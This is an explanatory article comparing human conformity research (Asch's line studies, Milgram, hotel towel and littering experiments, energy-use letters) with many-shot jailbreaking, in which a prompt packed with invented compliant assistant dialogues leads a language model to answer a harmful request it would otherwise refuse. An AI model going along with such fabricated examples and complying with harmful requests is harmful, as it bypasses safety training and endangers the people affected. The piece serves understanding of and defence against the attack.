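# Social Proof, Descriptive Norms and Many-Shot Jailbreaking

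## What are social proof, descriptive norms and many-shot jailbreaking?

Social proof means treating other people's behaviour as evidence of what is correct or acceptable to do. For example, a diner relies on it when choosing a full restaurant over the empty one next door. Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants. The attacker fills a model's input with dozens to hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with improper requests. The model then complies with another such request that it would otherwise have refused. In both cases, behaviour changes after many examples, but it is less clear whether the two have anything else in common.

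*A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) tests whether telling hotel guests what other guests do with their towels changes what they do with their own. The experimenters placed cards on towel racks in a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest. Some cards asked guests to reuse their towels to protect the environment. Others added that almost 75% of guests who received this request used their towels more than once, and invited the reader to join them. This addition told guests how others behaved but gave them no new reason to save water.

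*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which researchers sent a language model a single long message. The message contained a fictional script in which a user made one request after another that the model would normally refuse, and an assistant answered them all. It ended with a new request. The model had written none of the earlier answers, but when the script included enough of them, it answered the last request too.

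### What people take from other people

Robert Cialdini, the psychologist most closely associated with social proof, counts it among six principles of persuasion in an interview with his university's business school, *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (W. P. Carey School, 2007). One example there is a door-to-door fundraiser who shows each householder a list of neighbours who have already given.

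If the list works, it does so by conveying a norm, a word with two meanings that everyday speech doesn't keep separate. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes norms of "is" from norms of "ought". A descriptive norm, the "is" kind, is what most people in a group actually do, or what others believe they do. A pedestrian who looks up after seeing several strangers stare at the sky is following one. The paper explains the influence of descriptive norms with an informal piece of reasoning: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Copying the majority saves a person from having to think the matter through, and it usually turns out well.

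An injunctive norm is what most people in a group approve or disapprove of. It gets its force from expected disapproval, as when someone carries an empty cup for half a mile because dropping it would earn dirty looks. Descriptive and injunctive norms often coincide, since people mostly do what they approve of, but they can differ. On a pavement covered in wrappers, the descriptive norm is to litter, even though the injunctive norm is still not to.

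Many-shot jailbreaking seems to have the same structure, because the dialogues show an assistant doing what the model's training discourages. This comparison assumes that the model interprets the dialogues as examples of behavior and its training as a rule, which is part of what needs to be shown.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) drew a related distinction between two reasons people go along with others. Informational influence is following others because they may know better or, in the original definition, accepting information from someone else "as evidence about reality". For example, a traveller follows the crowd to the baggage carousel because the crowd probably knows the way. Normative influence is following others to gain their approval or avoid their disapproval, as when someone buys shoes they can't afford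 to impress people. Both examples come from opentextbc.ca's *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*.

Deutsch and Gerard point out that normative and informational influence usually occur together but need not. A person can say what the group wants to hear without believing it, or believe an opponent's information without wanting to agree with him.

Social proof is a form of informational influence, because it treats other people's behaviour as evidence. The towel card looks like a fairly pure case, since a guest alone in a washroom has nobody to impress, but the guest may still be trying to meet their own expectations. Deutsch and Gerard count the self among the possible sources of normative influence in a footnote, because people feel pride or guilt depending on whether they behave as they expect themselves to. The footnote matters more for language models, where it is unclear whether the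 compliant assistant in the script counts as another agent or as the model itself.

### How a language model comes to answer or refuse

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model's main training task as predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Given the words "The train leaves from platform", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as a sizeable one to "2" and a tiny one to "green". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A full answer takes hundreds of these steps. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers use vast quantities of text to adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually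 came next.

A model that has only been pretrained will continue any text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with ten more questions, since both occur in the text it learned from. Developers therefore train it further, partly by having it imitate good replies and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. The model still predicts tokens after safety training, but a refusal is now the likely continuation of a harmful request. A model's persona is the character whose manner and values its answers express, typically an assistant that is polite, eager to help and unwilling to help with certain things.

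The model also relies on role tags, which mark whether the user or the assistant is speaking in a prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that training gives each role a different standing. Most chat models also recognise a "system" role, which carries authoritative instructions. User text can contain anything, including rude words, typing errors and harmful requests, while assistant text is usually the model's own output and keeps within the rules. A many-shot prompt breaks this pattern by including assistant turns that the model never wrote and that its training discouraged.

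All this text has to fit into the context window, the text a language model can take into account at once. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that led the research, context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. Attacks that use hundreds of dialogues became practical only with that growth. Each example in a prompt is called a shot, which here usually means a question with an answer.

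In-context learning is a model's picking up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In Ackerman and Panickssery's illustration, the prompt pairs English words with their French translations, and the model then translates another English word without being told to. The effect is gone in a new conversation without the list. Anthropic calls many-shot jailbreaking a special case of in-context learning. If that is right, it casts doubt on the comparison with people, because a list of word pairs is not anybody's behaviour. If the model learns from the word pairs and from dialogues showing a compliant assistant by the same process, the social appearance of the dialogues could be incidental.

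Researchers measure the attack in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests a model answers instead of refusing; Anil and colleagues used a classifier, a program that sorts responses into kinds, to decide which answers counted. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a response, so a lower figure means a more likely response. To get the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01, and the negative log-likelihood is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. For a prompt with *n* shots, Anil and colleagues take the average, over many prompts, of

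−log P(a | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q)

where q₁, a₁ and so on are the example questions and answers, q is the final request and a is a compliant answer to it.

Negative log-likelihood can reveal changes that sampling misses. Suppose that extra shots raise the probability of a particular harmful answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Someone who samples a hundred responses will most likely never see that answer, with or without the extra shots, even though the negative log-likelihood falls from 11.5 to 6.9. However, this measure covers only particular wordings, and a model can comply in other words. Ackerman and Panickssery call it a proxy for what matters, which is whether the model complies.

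### Three meanings of "the same mechanism"

The claim that social proof and many-shot jailbreaking share a mechanism could mean any of three things. The weakest is that people and models show the same pattern of behaviour, in that both become more likely to do something after seeing more examples of it. A stronger claim is that both perform the same computation, such as inferring from the examples how to act. The strongest is that the same physical process occurs in both.

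The division comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what an information-processing system does, how it does it, and what physically carries it out. Ku and colleagues apply his scheme to minds and language models alike. (Marr gave the name "computational" to the question of what a system does. "Computation" here means the procedure, which he called the algorithm.)

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the scheme with the sorting of a list of names. Bubble sort compares neighbouring names and swaps any pair in the wrong order until no pair needs swapping. Merge sort divides the list, sorts each half and merges the halves. Given the same names, both return the same alphabetical list, so their behaviour is the same even though their computation differs. If a clerk carries out merge sort with index cards and a laptop carries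 it out in software, the computation is the same but the physical process differs, since the clerk moves cards by hand and the laptop moves electric charge. The physical details determine which procedure is running, and the procedure determines the output, but neither implication holds in reverse.

People and language models are physically different, since brains are living tissue and models run as arithmetic on chips. Ku and colleagues include a model's artificial neurons and circuits under physical realisation, so one can still ask whether these resemble anything in a brain. Most of the disagreement, though, is about the computation.

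Several mechanisms could explain why models comply after enough examples. A model might use the dialogues as evidence of what is acceptable in the situation, much as a guest might use the 75% figure. It might simply continue a pattern, as it does with French vocabulary. Or it might treat the assistant's turns as its own past behavior and adopt the persona of an assistant that answers everything. This last possibility resembles what Cialdini calls consistency, people's tendency to act in line with their own past conduct, which he lists as a separate principle from social proof.

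### Telling the accounts apart

To settle the matter, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, recommend looking for characteristic errors, biases and other patterns. Comparing successes isn't enough because different procedures can produce the same result, as the sorting example shows. Sorting procedures also have characteristic patterns. For a thousand names, bubble sort needs up to 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the first figure and little more than doubles the second. An observer could therefore tell which procedure was running by counting comparisons, without looking inside the machine.

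Cialdini and colleagues had to solve the same problem with people. If visitors to a car park litter more when litter already covers the floor, they may be following the descriptive norm, imitating the last person they saw, or assuming that one more handbill will do little further damage. To separate these explanations, the researchers had an accomplice drop a handbill on a clean floor in front of the visitor. Visitors should then litter more if they are imitating the accomplice, or if they are thinking about damage, since the floor is no longer spotless. They should litter less if they are following the norm, because a lone handbill draws attention to how clean everyone else has left the floor.

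One comparable test for many-shot jailbreaking is to vary whose behaviour the examples show. Cialdini named "multiple others and similar others" as the amplifiers of social proof, so if models respond to something like social proof, the examples should keep some of their effect when the compliant speaker is another assistant or a crowd of people. If a model is staying consistent with its own earlier behaviour, the effect should depend on the speaker being the model itself. If it is only continuing a pattern, the speaker's name should matter little, provided the pattern stays easy to pick out.

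Another test is whether repeated or irrelevant examples have an effect. New evidence should change an observer's judgment, but repeats of the same evidence should not. An observer might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against an act's being acceptable, and double the odds in favour for each independent person who performs it. Ten people would multiply the odds by 1,024 and leave the observer about evenly divided. If the ten were really one person seen ten times, the odds should still be 500 to 1 against. We should not expect a process that only registers how often a pattern occurs to make that correction, or to ignore examples irrelevant to the request. People may not reason like this ideal observer either, so the useful comparison is with how they actually respond to redundant evidence.

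Social proof and many-shot jailbreaking can also be compared by how the effect grows with the number of examples, much as sorting procedures can be compared by how many comparisons they make. The effect may level off after a few examples or keep rising through hundreds. Matching curves would be weaker evidence of a shared process than they look, because quite different processes can produce the same shape and the vertical axes often differ. A conformity experiment may measure how many people go along, while a model experiment may plot negative log-likelihood, and these measures are not interchangeable.

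The accounts also differ over what should weaken the effect. Deutsch and Gerard reasoned that normative influence should shrink when judgments are anonymous, and that people who have already committed to a judgment should be harder to sway. It is hard to say what anonymity would mean for a language model, which has no standing to lose with a fictional assistant. Commitment translates more easily, perhaps as an earlier refusal in the same conversation. Developers can also use measures that have no equivalent for a hotel guest, such as retraining the model on examples of the attack, but their success would tell us little about social proof. Disclosure would tell us more, because it can be tried on both. A guest who learns that the hotel made up its 75% figure loses the evidence for following the crowd, and a researcher can check whether a model behaves differently when the prompt states that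 the dialogues are invented.

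## How far do people go along with a group?

In the 1950s Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, studied what people do when a whole group contradicts something they can plainly see. His experiments are relevant to many-shot jailbreaking because the pressure comes from a series of scripted wrong answers to a question the participant would otherwise get right.

### Asch's line judgments

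In the basic procedure of Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), seven to nine male students sat in a classroom for what looked like a test of eyesight. The experimenter put up one card with a single vertical line and another with three, and asked each man in turn to call out the number of the line that matched the single line. All but one of the men were confederates, who posed as participants but followed the experimenter's instructions. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before he did.

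The confederates answered correctly on six of the 18 comparisons, including the first two, which helped make them look trustworthy. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was between ¾ and 1¾ inches too long or too short. For example, they matched a three-inch standard with a 3¾-inch line on one trial and a 4¼-inch line on a later one. Asch told the confederates to speak clearly but not to argue, look at the participant or act surprised at his answers, so nobody urged him to agree.

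A control group of 37 students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, and got less than 1% wrong. The 123 students who faced the majority got 36.8% of the critical trials wrong. When the majority was right, these same students made only three errors in 738 judgments, so nerves about speaking in public can't explain the difference.

Participants varied widely around the average. Of the 123, 29 never went along with the majority, 59 did so between one and seven times, and 35 did so eight times or more, including six who yielded on all 12 trials. Three quarters of the participants conformed at least once, but overall they gave the right answer almost two thirds of the time. Asch stressed the second figure and concluded that what the men saw influenced them more than what the group said.

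Most participants settled early into either yielding or resisting. More than half of those who ever yielded did so by the second critical trial, and only 7% first yielded in the second half. Those who yielded on the first critical trial made an average of 7.6 errors in the remaining 11. Asch thought participants kept to their early pattern because they felt committed to being consistent. If so, some of the later errors were due as much to a participant's own earlier answers as to the group's, and social proof is hard to separate from consistency even in people.

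Asch interviewed each participant straight afterwards. Some had reasoned from the size of the majority, like the man who said, "There's a greater probability of eight being right." Others had wanted to avoid standing out, and one explained that "it was more pleasant to agree than to disagree." Many errors contradicted what the participant clearly saw. In other cases the man had come to distrust his eyes and gave the majority the benefit of the doubt. A very few insisted to the end that every line they had chosen had looked right.

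*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), an article for a general audience, reported further reasons for going along. Some participants yielded so as not to spoil the experimenter's results, and some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many who went along suspected that the others were just following the first man to answer. That would have made the majority's agreement worth little more than one man's opinion, but these participants still yielded when their turn came. Independent participants had doubts too. Of the men with no more than two errors, 45% admitted feeling tempted to answer as the others did, compared with 85% of those with three or more.

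The interviews are weaker evidence than the error counts. Asch changed the questions over time, and most of the conversation took place before he revealed the trick, when participants were still on their guard. The 58 who said how often they had yielded underestimated it by four errors on average. Some who had yielded ten times or more recalled doing so once or twice. Asch attributed most of this to reluctance to admit an unpleasant fact. A person's account of why he conformed therefore needs checking against what he does when the situation changes.

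### Public and anonymous answers

Deutsch and Gerard tested their prediction that letting people answer anonymously would weaken normative influence but leave informational influence unchanged.

In their experiment, 101 students at New York University judged Asch's lines against a majority of three. Each student went through the series twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, for a total of 24 critical trials. In the face-to-face condition, students called out their answers in front of three confederates, as in Asch's classroom. In the anonymous condition, four real participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed that he or she was Subject 3, and lights on a panel seemed to show how the other three had answered, but a hidden accomplice controlled the lights.

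Deutsch and Gerard counted the errors that went in the majority's direction:

| Condition | Participants | Mean errors out of 24 | Share of critical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 13 | 7.08 | 30% |
| Anonymous | 13 | 5.92 | 25% |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the best groups | 15 | 12.47 | 52% |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 11 | 3.90 | 16% |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on unsigned paper | 11 | 1.37 | 6% |
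| Anonymous, after writing an answer on signed paper | 13 | 1.38 | 6% |

Anonymity reduced the errors by only about a sixth. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining errors to informational influence, since three matching answers give a person some reason to doubt their own eyes even when nobody is watching. They compared this to a trusted measuring instrument disagreeing with a person's judgment. The reading might change the person's mind, even though the instrument can neither approve nor disapprove. On this view, informational influence doesn't need a social source, so something like it could occur in a language model.

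The partitions may not have removed normative influence completely. Questionnaires showed that many participants hadn't realised that the others couldn't tell which answers were theirs. Deutsch and Gerard expected that the drop would have been larger if they had made this clearer.

The prize had a much bigger effect than the partitions. The experimenters told these participants that they belonged to one of 20 groups, and that every member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, errors more than doubled. Seven of the 15 participants mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the other members, while nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that even a trivial, artificial group creates strong normative influence. Participants might also have trusted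 the others more because a prize was at stake, but Deutsch and Gerard argued that participants in both conditions already had reason to think the others were trying to be accurate.

Committing to an answer reduced conformity more than privacy did. Participants who first wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper made few errors, even when the experimenter told them not to sign it and said nobody would collect it. Writing on an erasable pad and wiping it after each trial helped less. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that the participants with paper suspected someone would read it. Writing the answer down also kept participants from misremembering what they had first seen, so pride in sticking to their answer may not be the only reason they made few errors.

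### Replications since Asch

Deutsch and Gerard's figures are rough because they had only 13 people per condition, and Asch's participants were all white male American students. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants gave the majority's wrong answer on 29% of critical trials. The average was 25% in the experiments that used Asch's own 1956 lines and live confederates, so his 36.8% was above average.

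Part of the difference may be due to when the experiments were run. In the 97 American experiments, conformity declined from the 1950s onwards, by about 0.08 of a standard deviation per decade after Bond and Smith allowed for differences in method. The effect of the majority across all the experiments was 0.92 of a standard deviation. Bond and Smith found that a curve fitted the figures no better than a straight line, although other researchers had linked rises and falls in conformity to politics, such as the questioning mood of students during the Vietnam War.

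Conformity was also higher in collectivist countries, where people put more weight on the goals of their family or group, than in individualist ones. Bond and Smith had expected this because they thought Asch's task mainly measures public compliance, in which people give the group's answer aloud but privately keep their own. The result fits that view but doesn't prove it, since people in collectivist countries may also place more trust in what others report.

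In the American experiments, women conformed somewhat more than men, and participants of both sexes conformed less when the majority came from outside their own group. They conformed more when the majority's error was small. This looks like informational influence, because a small error is easier to believe, but Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that uncertainty would also make people more open to normative influence. Because human conformity varies with who is answering, when and with whom, a language model's rate can be compared only with a range of human rates, not a single one.

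In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces conformity. They recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each of them among five confederates, who answered wrongly on six of ten line judgments. Participants who were not paid for accuracy gave the wrong answer on 33% of those six trials. Others, chosen at random, earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. The small reward therefore reduced conformity, but most of the effect remained. A larger reward might reduce it further. Franzen and Mader also measured intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval, none of which clearly predicted who would conform. People who were more open to experience did conform less, but Franzen and Mader say this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

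Rewarding accuracy doesn't always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen while two confederates gave wrong answers. When the task was easy, a $20 prize for the most accurate participants cut conformity by about half, to 15%. When the task was hard, the prize increased conformity. The sample was small, but the reversal makes sense if both motives are at work. A prize gives people a reason to ignore the others' disapproval when they can see the answer, and to take the others more seriously when they can't.

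Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, after the confederates had all given the same answer. Asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said yes when the confederates had said yes, and 29% did when the confederates had said no. The gap across the five questions averaged 38 percentage points. This figure and the 33% for the lines measure different things, although Franzen and Mader remark on how close they are. The 38 points are the difference between two groups pushed in opposite directions, while the 33% is the share of answers in which people followed a plainly wrong majority. The political result shows that a group can change what people say on questions with no correct answer. But the questions were mild, and participants may not have thought about them much before.

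### From judging lines to giving shocks

A wrong answer about a line hurts nobody, so a closer human comparison with many-shot jailbreaking would involve people doing things they normally think wrong. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, Stanley Milgram was intrigued by Asch's results but wanted to study behaviour that mattered more to the person than judging lines, so he asked whether other people could pressure someone into an immoral act.

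Milgram's best-known experiment tested obedience to an authority, without a group. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) had an experimenter order each participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, supposedly as part of a study of learning. The generator had 30 switches, labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The other person was a confederate who received no shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 obeyed to the last switch and 14 stopped earlier. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram regarded such obedience as psychologically very different from acting of one's own accord. His experiments with added peers are better evidence of how people follow a group.

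In a study published in 1964, Milgram replaced the experimenter's orders with suggestions from peers. Two confederates posed as fellow teachers, and each time the learner made a mistake, they proposed a shock one step higher than the last. The participant also proposed a level, and the group gave the lowest of the three, so he could keep the shocks weak by naming a low one. Even so, participants gave much stronger shocks than people who chose the level alone. The peers changed what participants did to another person as well as what they said. But because the peers recommended each increase, participants may have responded to their evident approval of stronger shocks, an injunctive norm, as much as to their example.

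In Milgram's 1965 study, the experimenter again ordered the participant to continue, but this time the peers resisted. Two confederates who shared the teaching refused to go on, one at 150 volts and the other at 210. Of 40 participants, 36 stopped before the end, compared with 14 of 40 in the version without peers. The refusals could have influenced participants in three ways. They showed that people could stop without anything terrible happening to them, they suggested that other reasonable people thought the shocks were wrong, and they meant that anyone who continued did so in front of two people who had refused. The first two explanations are informational and the third is normative, but we can't tell from the obedience figures how much each contributed.

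Milgram's procedure has drawn heavy criticism. The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that he had exposed people to severe distress and abused their trust. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued a few years later that many participants may have guessed the shocks were fake, since a respectable university was unlikely to let anyone come to serious harm. Gina Perry, who later worked through Milgram's recordings and papers, reported that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed reluctant participants harder than the published accounts suggest. Given the possible disbelief and the improvised pressure, 26 out of 40 isn't a reliable estimate of the share of people who would knowingly harm a stranger. The comparison between conditions is less affected, provided these problems influenced each condition equally. They may not have, because seeing two colleagues walk out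 could have made the danger seem more real.

### Brain signals and the question of motive

In 2009 Vasily Klucharev and colleagues scanned women's brains as the women rated the attractiveness of faces and then saw what they believed was a large group's average rating. When the two ratings conflicted, activity rose in a part of the medial frontal cortex that responds to errors and fell in the ventral striatum, which responds to reward. The stronger this response, the more likely a woman was to move her rating towards the group's when she saw the face again. A 2016 meta-analysis by Haiyan Wu, Yi Luo and Chunliang Feng found a similar pattern.

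Klucharev and colleagues likened the signal to the one the brain produces when an outcome is worse than expected and a person learns to act differently next time. This comparison helps explain how disagreement leads to change, but explains little about why disagreement is unwelcome. People might dislike it because it suggests they are probably mistaken or because it makes them the odd one out, and either could produce the same signal.

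The behavioural evidence on motive is also more mixed than Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggests. Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between experiments in which the majority learned the participant's answer and those in which it did not. However, only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and participants in such studies could still expect the experimenter to know it. Bond and Smith also compared groups sitting face to face with groups in separate booths. In the American experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines or similar ones, people conformed more face to face, as Deutsch and Gerard had found. In the remaining experiments, people conformed more in the booths, perhaps because those experiments differed from Asch's in other ways.

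In experiments close to Asch's, people seem to conform only modestly more in public than in private. In both settings, some people don't go along with a unanimous group. In each experiment that Bond and Smith collected, participants followed the majority on at most 60% of critical trials, and in some experiments they never followed it.

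## How much does learning what most people do change behaviour?

Asch's participants sat among the people who contradicted them. More often, people learn what others do indirectly, from a printed percentage or the litter on a floor, with nobody there to approve or disapprove. Researchers have tested how this information changes behaviour in car parks, hotels and homes. The effects are mostly small, and some of the best-known ones failed to replicate when other researchers repeated the experiments.

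### Litter and attention

According to the focus theory of Cialdini and colleagues, a norm affects behaviour mainly while a person is paying attention to it. A clean floor is evidence that others don't litter, but a driver who is thinking about the journey home may not notice it. Drawing the driver's attention to the floor should strengthen the effect of whichever norm the floor shows.

The car park experiment tested this idea by having an accomplice drop a handbill in front of some visitors. All 139 visitors then found a handbill under their own windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. When the accomplice walked past without dropping a handbill, 14% of visitors littered on a clean floor and 32% on a littered one. When the accomplice dropped one, the figures were 6% and 54%. Both changes are in the direction focus theory predicts. However, the fall from 14% to 6%, which is the result that distinguishes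 focus theory from its rivals, could easily be due to chance.

Cialdini and colleagues tested twice more whether people litter less when they see a single piece of litter than when they see none. At an amusement park, 18% of visitors dropped a leaflet on a clean path, compared with 10% when one leaflet already lay there and about 40% when there were eight or sixteen. The drop from 18% to 10% could again be chance. The researchers then put fliers in the mailboxes of a women's dormitory and observed 484 residents. When the floor was clean, 10.7% littered, compared with 3.6% when it held a single piece of watermelon rind and 26.7% when litter covered it. This time the drop, from 10.7% to 3.6%, was statistically significant.

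Three decades later, Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct*, repeated the test in two field experiments and one online experiment, with a total of 1,798 participants. People again littered less in clean places than in littered ones. But a single piece of litter led to as much littering as a fully littered setting, the opposite of the original result. In a follow-up experiment, the single piece did make people think more about the norm against littering, so it seems to attract attention as Cialdini and colleagues proposed, but it didn't have the expected effect on behaviour. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021), in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing*, replied that the replication fits badly with other research on norms and with its own follow-up.

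The idea that norms affect behaviour when people are paying attention to them has some support apart from the disputed finding about a piece of litter. In three experiments with 552 adults, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) found that people kept to the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to it. It has become less certain that a descriptive norm, rather than one of the rival explanations, is the reason people litter more where others have littered.

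The effect also occurs on ordinary streets. In *The power of a bad example*, Dur and Vollaard (2015) studied a residential area where a randomly chosen part received much less street cleaning for three months. Some residents began to clean up after themselves, but the tendency to litter more was stronger. Both responses continued for some time after the experiment ended.

### Towels and guests in the same room

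Hotel guests can learn what others do from a number on a card instead of from visible traces of behaviour. In the first towel experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 35.1% of guests reused a towel after reading the environmental appeal, and 44.1% did so when the card added that almost 75% of guests took part. The 75% figure came from the company that supplied such cards and covered reuse at any time during a stay. The researchers' own figures were much lower partly because they counted only each guest's first eligible day.

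In their second experiment, Goldstein and colleagues varied whose behaviour the card described. Earlier research had found that people tend to follow others who share their age, sex or attitudes, and the researchers suspected that sharing a situation matters too. They kept the figure at about 75% but attributed it to the hotel's guests, to guests who had stayed in that particular room, to fellow citizens, or to men and women. Guests who saw the room card reused their towels most often, at a rate of 49.3%, compared with 42.8% for the other three cards combined.

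Guests weren't following the group they cared about most. When the researchers asked 53 other people how important various identities were to them, being a guest in a particular room averaged 1.96 on a seven-point scale, while being a citizen, a man or woman, or an environmentalist averaged 5.12. The room card wasn't better evidence either, because a room's previous occupants know no more about reusing towels than other guests do, and there are fewer of them. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that people learn from experience to trust local habits and then apply the lesson where it doesn't fit. They also raised the possibility that sharing something uncommon with a few strangers creates a feeling of connection. On either account, guests weren't weighing the evidence as an ideal observer would.

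In *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the comparison in two German hotels, with 724 observations in one and 204 in the other. The table shows the share of guests who reused a towel in these hotels and in the second American experiment.

| Card | American hotel | Larger German hotel | Smaller German hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | not tested | not tested | 64.3% |
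| Environmental appeal | 37.2% | 83.7% | 93.3% |
| 75% of hotel guests | 44.0% | 85.6% | 71.8% |
| 75% of guests in this room | 49.3% | 78.0% | 82.0% |

In the larger German hotel, the norm cards did no better than the environmental appeal, and the room card did significantly worse than the hotel-wide one. In the smaller hotel, guests reused more towels with a card than without one, but the environmental appeal worked better than the norm cards. The room card did better than the hotel-wide card there, but the difference could be due to chance.

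One explanation is that a claim of 75% can't raise towel reuse much in a hotel where over 80% of guests already reuse their towels. But when Bohner and Schlüter asked 64 Germans to estimate the share of guests who do so, the average guess was 46%, so most guests should have found 75% higher than they expected. Bohner and Schlüter suggest that people who care strongly about the environment may attend more to the reasons for saving water than to what others do. They also describe a study in Alpine resorts by Gerhard Reese and colleagues. Guests there used fewer towels with the room card than with the hotel-wide one, but the norm cards together had no significant advantage over the plain appeal.

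*Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Can Reconcile Seemingly Inconsistent Results* (Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers, 2016) pooled the observations from seven studies of hotel towel reuse. Most of the studies had found no significant effect. The pooled data gave a Bayes factor of 36.89 in favour of norm messages, meaning the data were about 37 times as probable if the messages work as if they don't.

Carlsson and colleagues (2017) objected that this method treats guests from different hotels as if they had all stayed in one. Hotels differ in how many guests reuse towels anyway and in how many received each card, and pooling mixes these differences up with the card's effect. For example, pooling the first two studies gave an effect of 0.340 on the log-odds scale, but adding a third study with a smaller effect, 0.206, raised the combined effect to 0.361. When Carlsson and colleagues calculated each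 study's effect separately and then averaged them, adding the third study lowered the result to 0.298, as one would expect.

Across all seven studies, they estimated an average log odds ratio of 0.226, which multiplies the odds of reuse by about 1.25. That would raise the share of guests who reuse towels from 40% to about 46% in one hotel, or from 80% to about 83% in another. The evidence for any effect was also weaker, with a Bayes factor between 7 and 12 assuming the same effect in every hotel. It became inconclusive when they allowed the effect to vary slightly between studies. They found no sign that unpublished failures had distorted the result.

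### Neighbours' electricity use

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, predicted that telling people what is average would draw those above and below the average towards the middle. They left cards on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California. Each card showed how much electricity the household had used, how much the average neighbour had used, and some ways to save energy.

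Over the following week, households that had been above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 6%. Households below the average increased theirs by 0.89 kilowatt-hours, or about 9%. Schultz and colleagues give effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.52, based on how each group changed from its own baseline. Both changes were less than a fifth of the standard deviation between households, which was 7.10 kilowatt-hours. The low users' consumption was still up three weeks later. Low users whose card also carried a hand-drawn smiling face, a sign of approval, showed no significant rise.

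Every household in the experiment received feedback, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. A household that used unusually little electricity during the two-week baseline will probably use more later, with or without feedback, and one that used unusually much will probably use less. This drift would produce the same movement towards the average as an effect of the feedback. The drift should also have appeared in the households that received a smiling face, and its absence there is evidence against this explanation. However, the main tests compared each group with its own earlier use rather than with the other groups.

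*Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) used far more data and had a control group. It covers randomised trials on 600,000 households across the United States, in which the company Opower sent letters comparing the recipient's electricity use with that of their neighbours. The letters reduced electricity use by an average of 2.0%, about as much as a short-run price increase of 11 to 20% would. The heaviest-using tenth of households cut their use by 6.3%. The lightest-using tenth cut theirs by 0.3%, whereas low users in San Marcos had increased their use towards the average.

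J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary *Opower* that the reduction varied from 1.4% to 3.3% between utilities. The average saving of 0.62 kilowatt-hours a day is roughly what a 60-watt bulb uses in ten hours. The letters also gave energy-saving advice, which may account for some of the saving, and Allcott's comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the information about neighbours.

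The letters also had a lasting effect. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that when the letters stopped after two years, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year, perhaps because households had formed habits or bought better appliances. The effects of in-context learning, by contrast, do not carry over to a new conversation.

### The effect of publication bias

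In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 results from over 200 publications on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Norm messages are one kind of nudge, and changing the default is another. The average effect across all kinds of nudge was 0.43 of a standard deviation, a little under half of the 0.92 that Bond and Smith found for Asch's line task.

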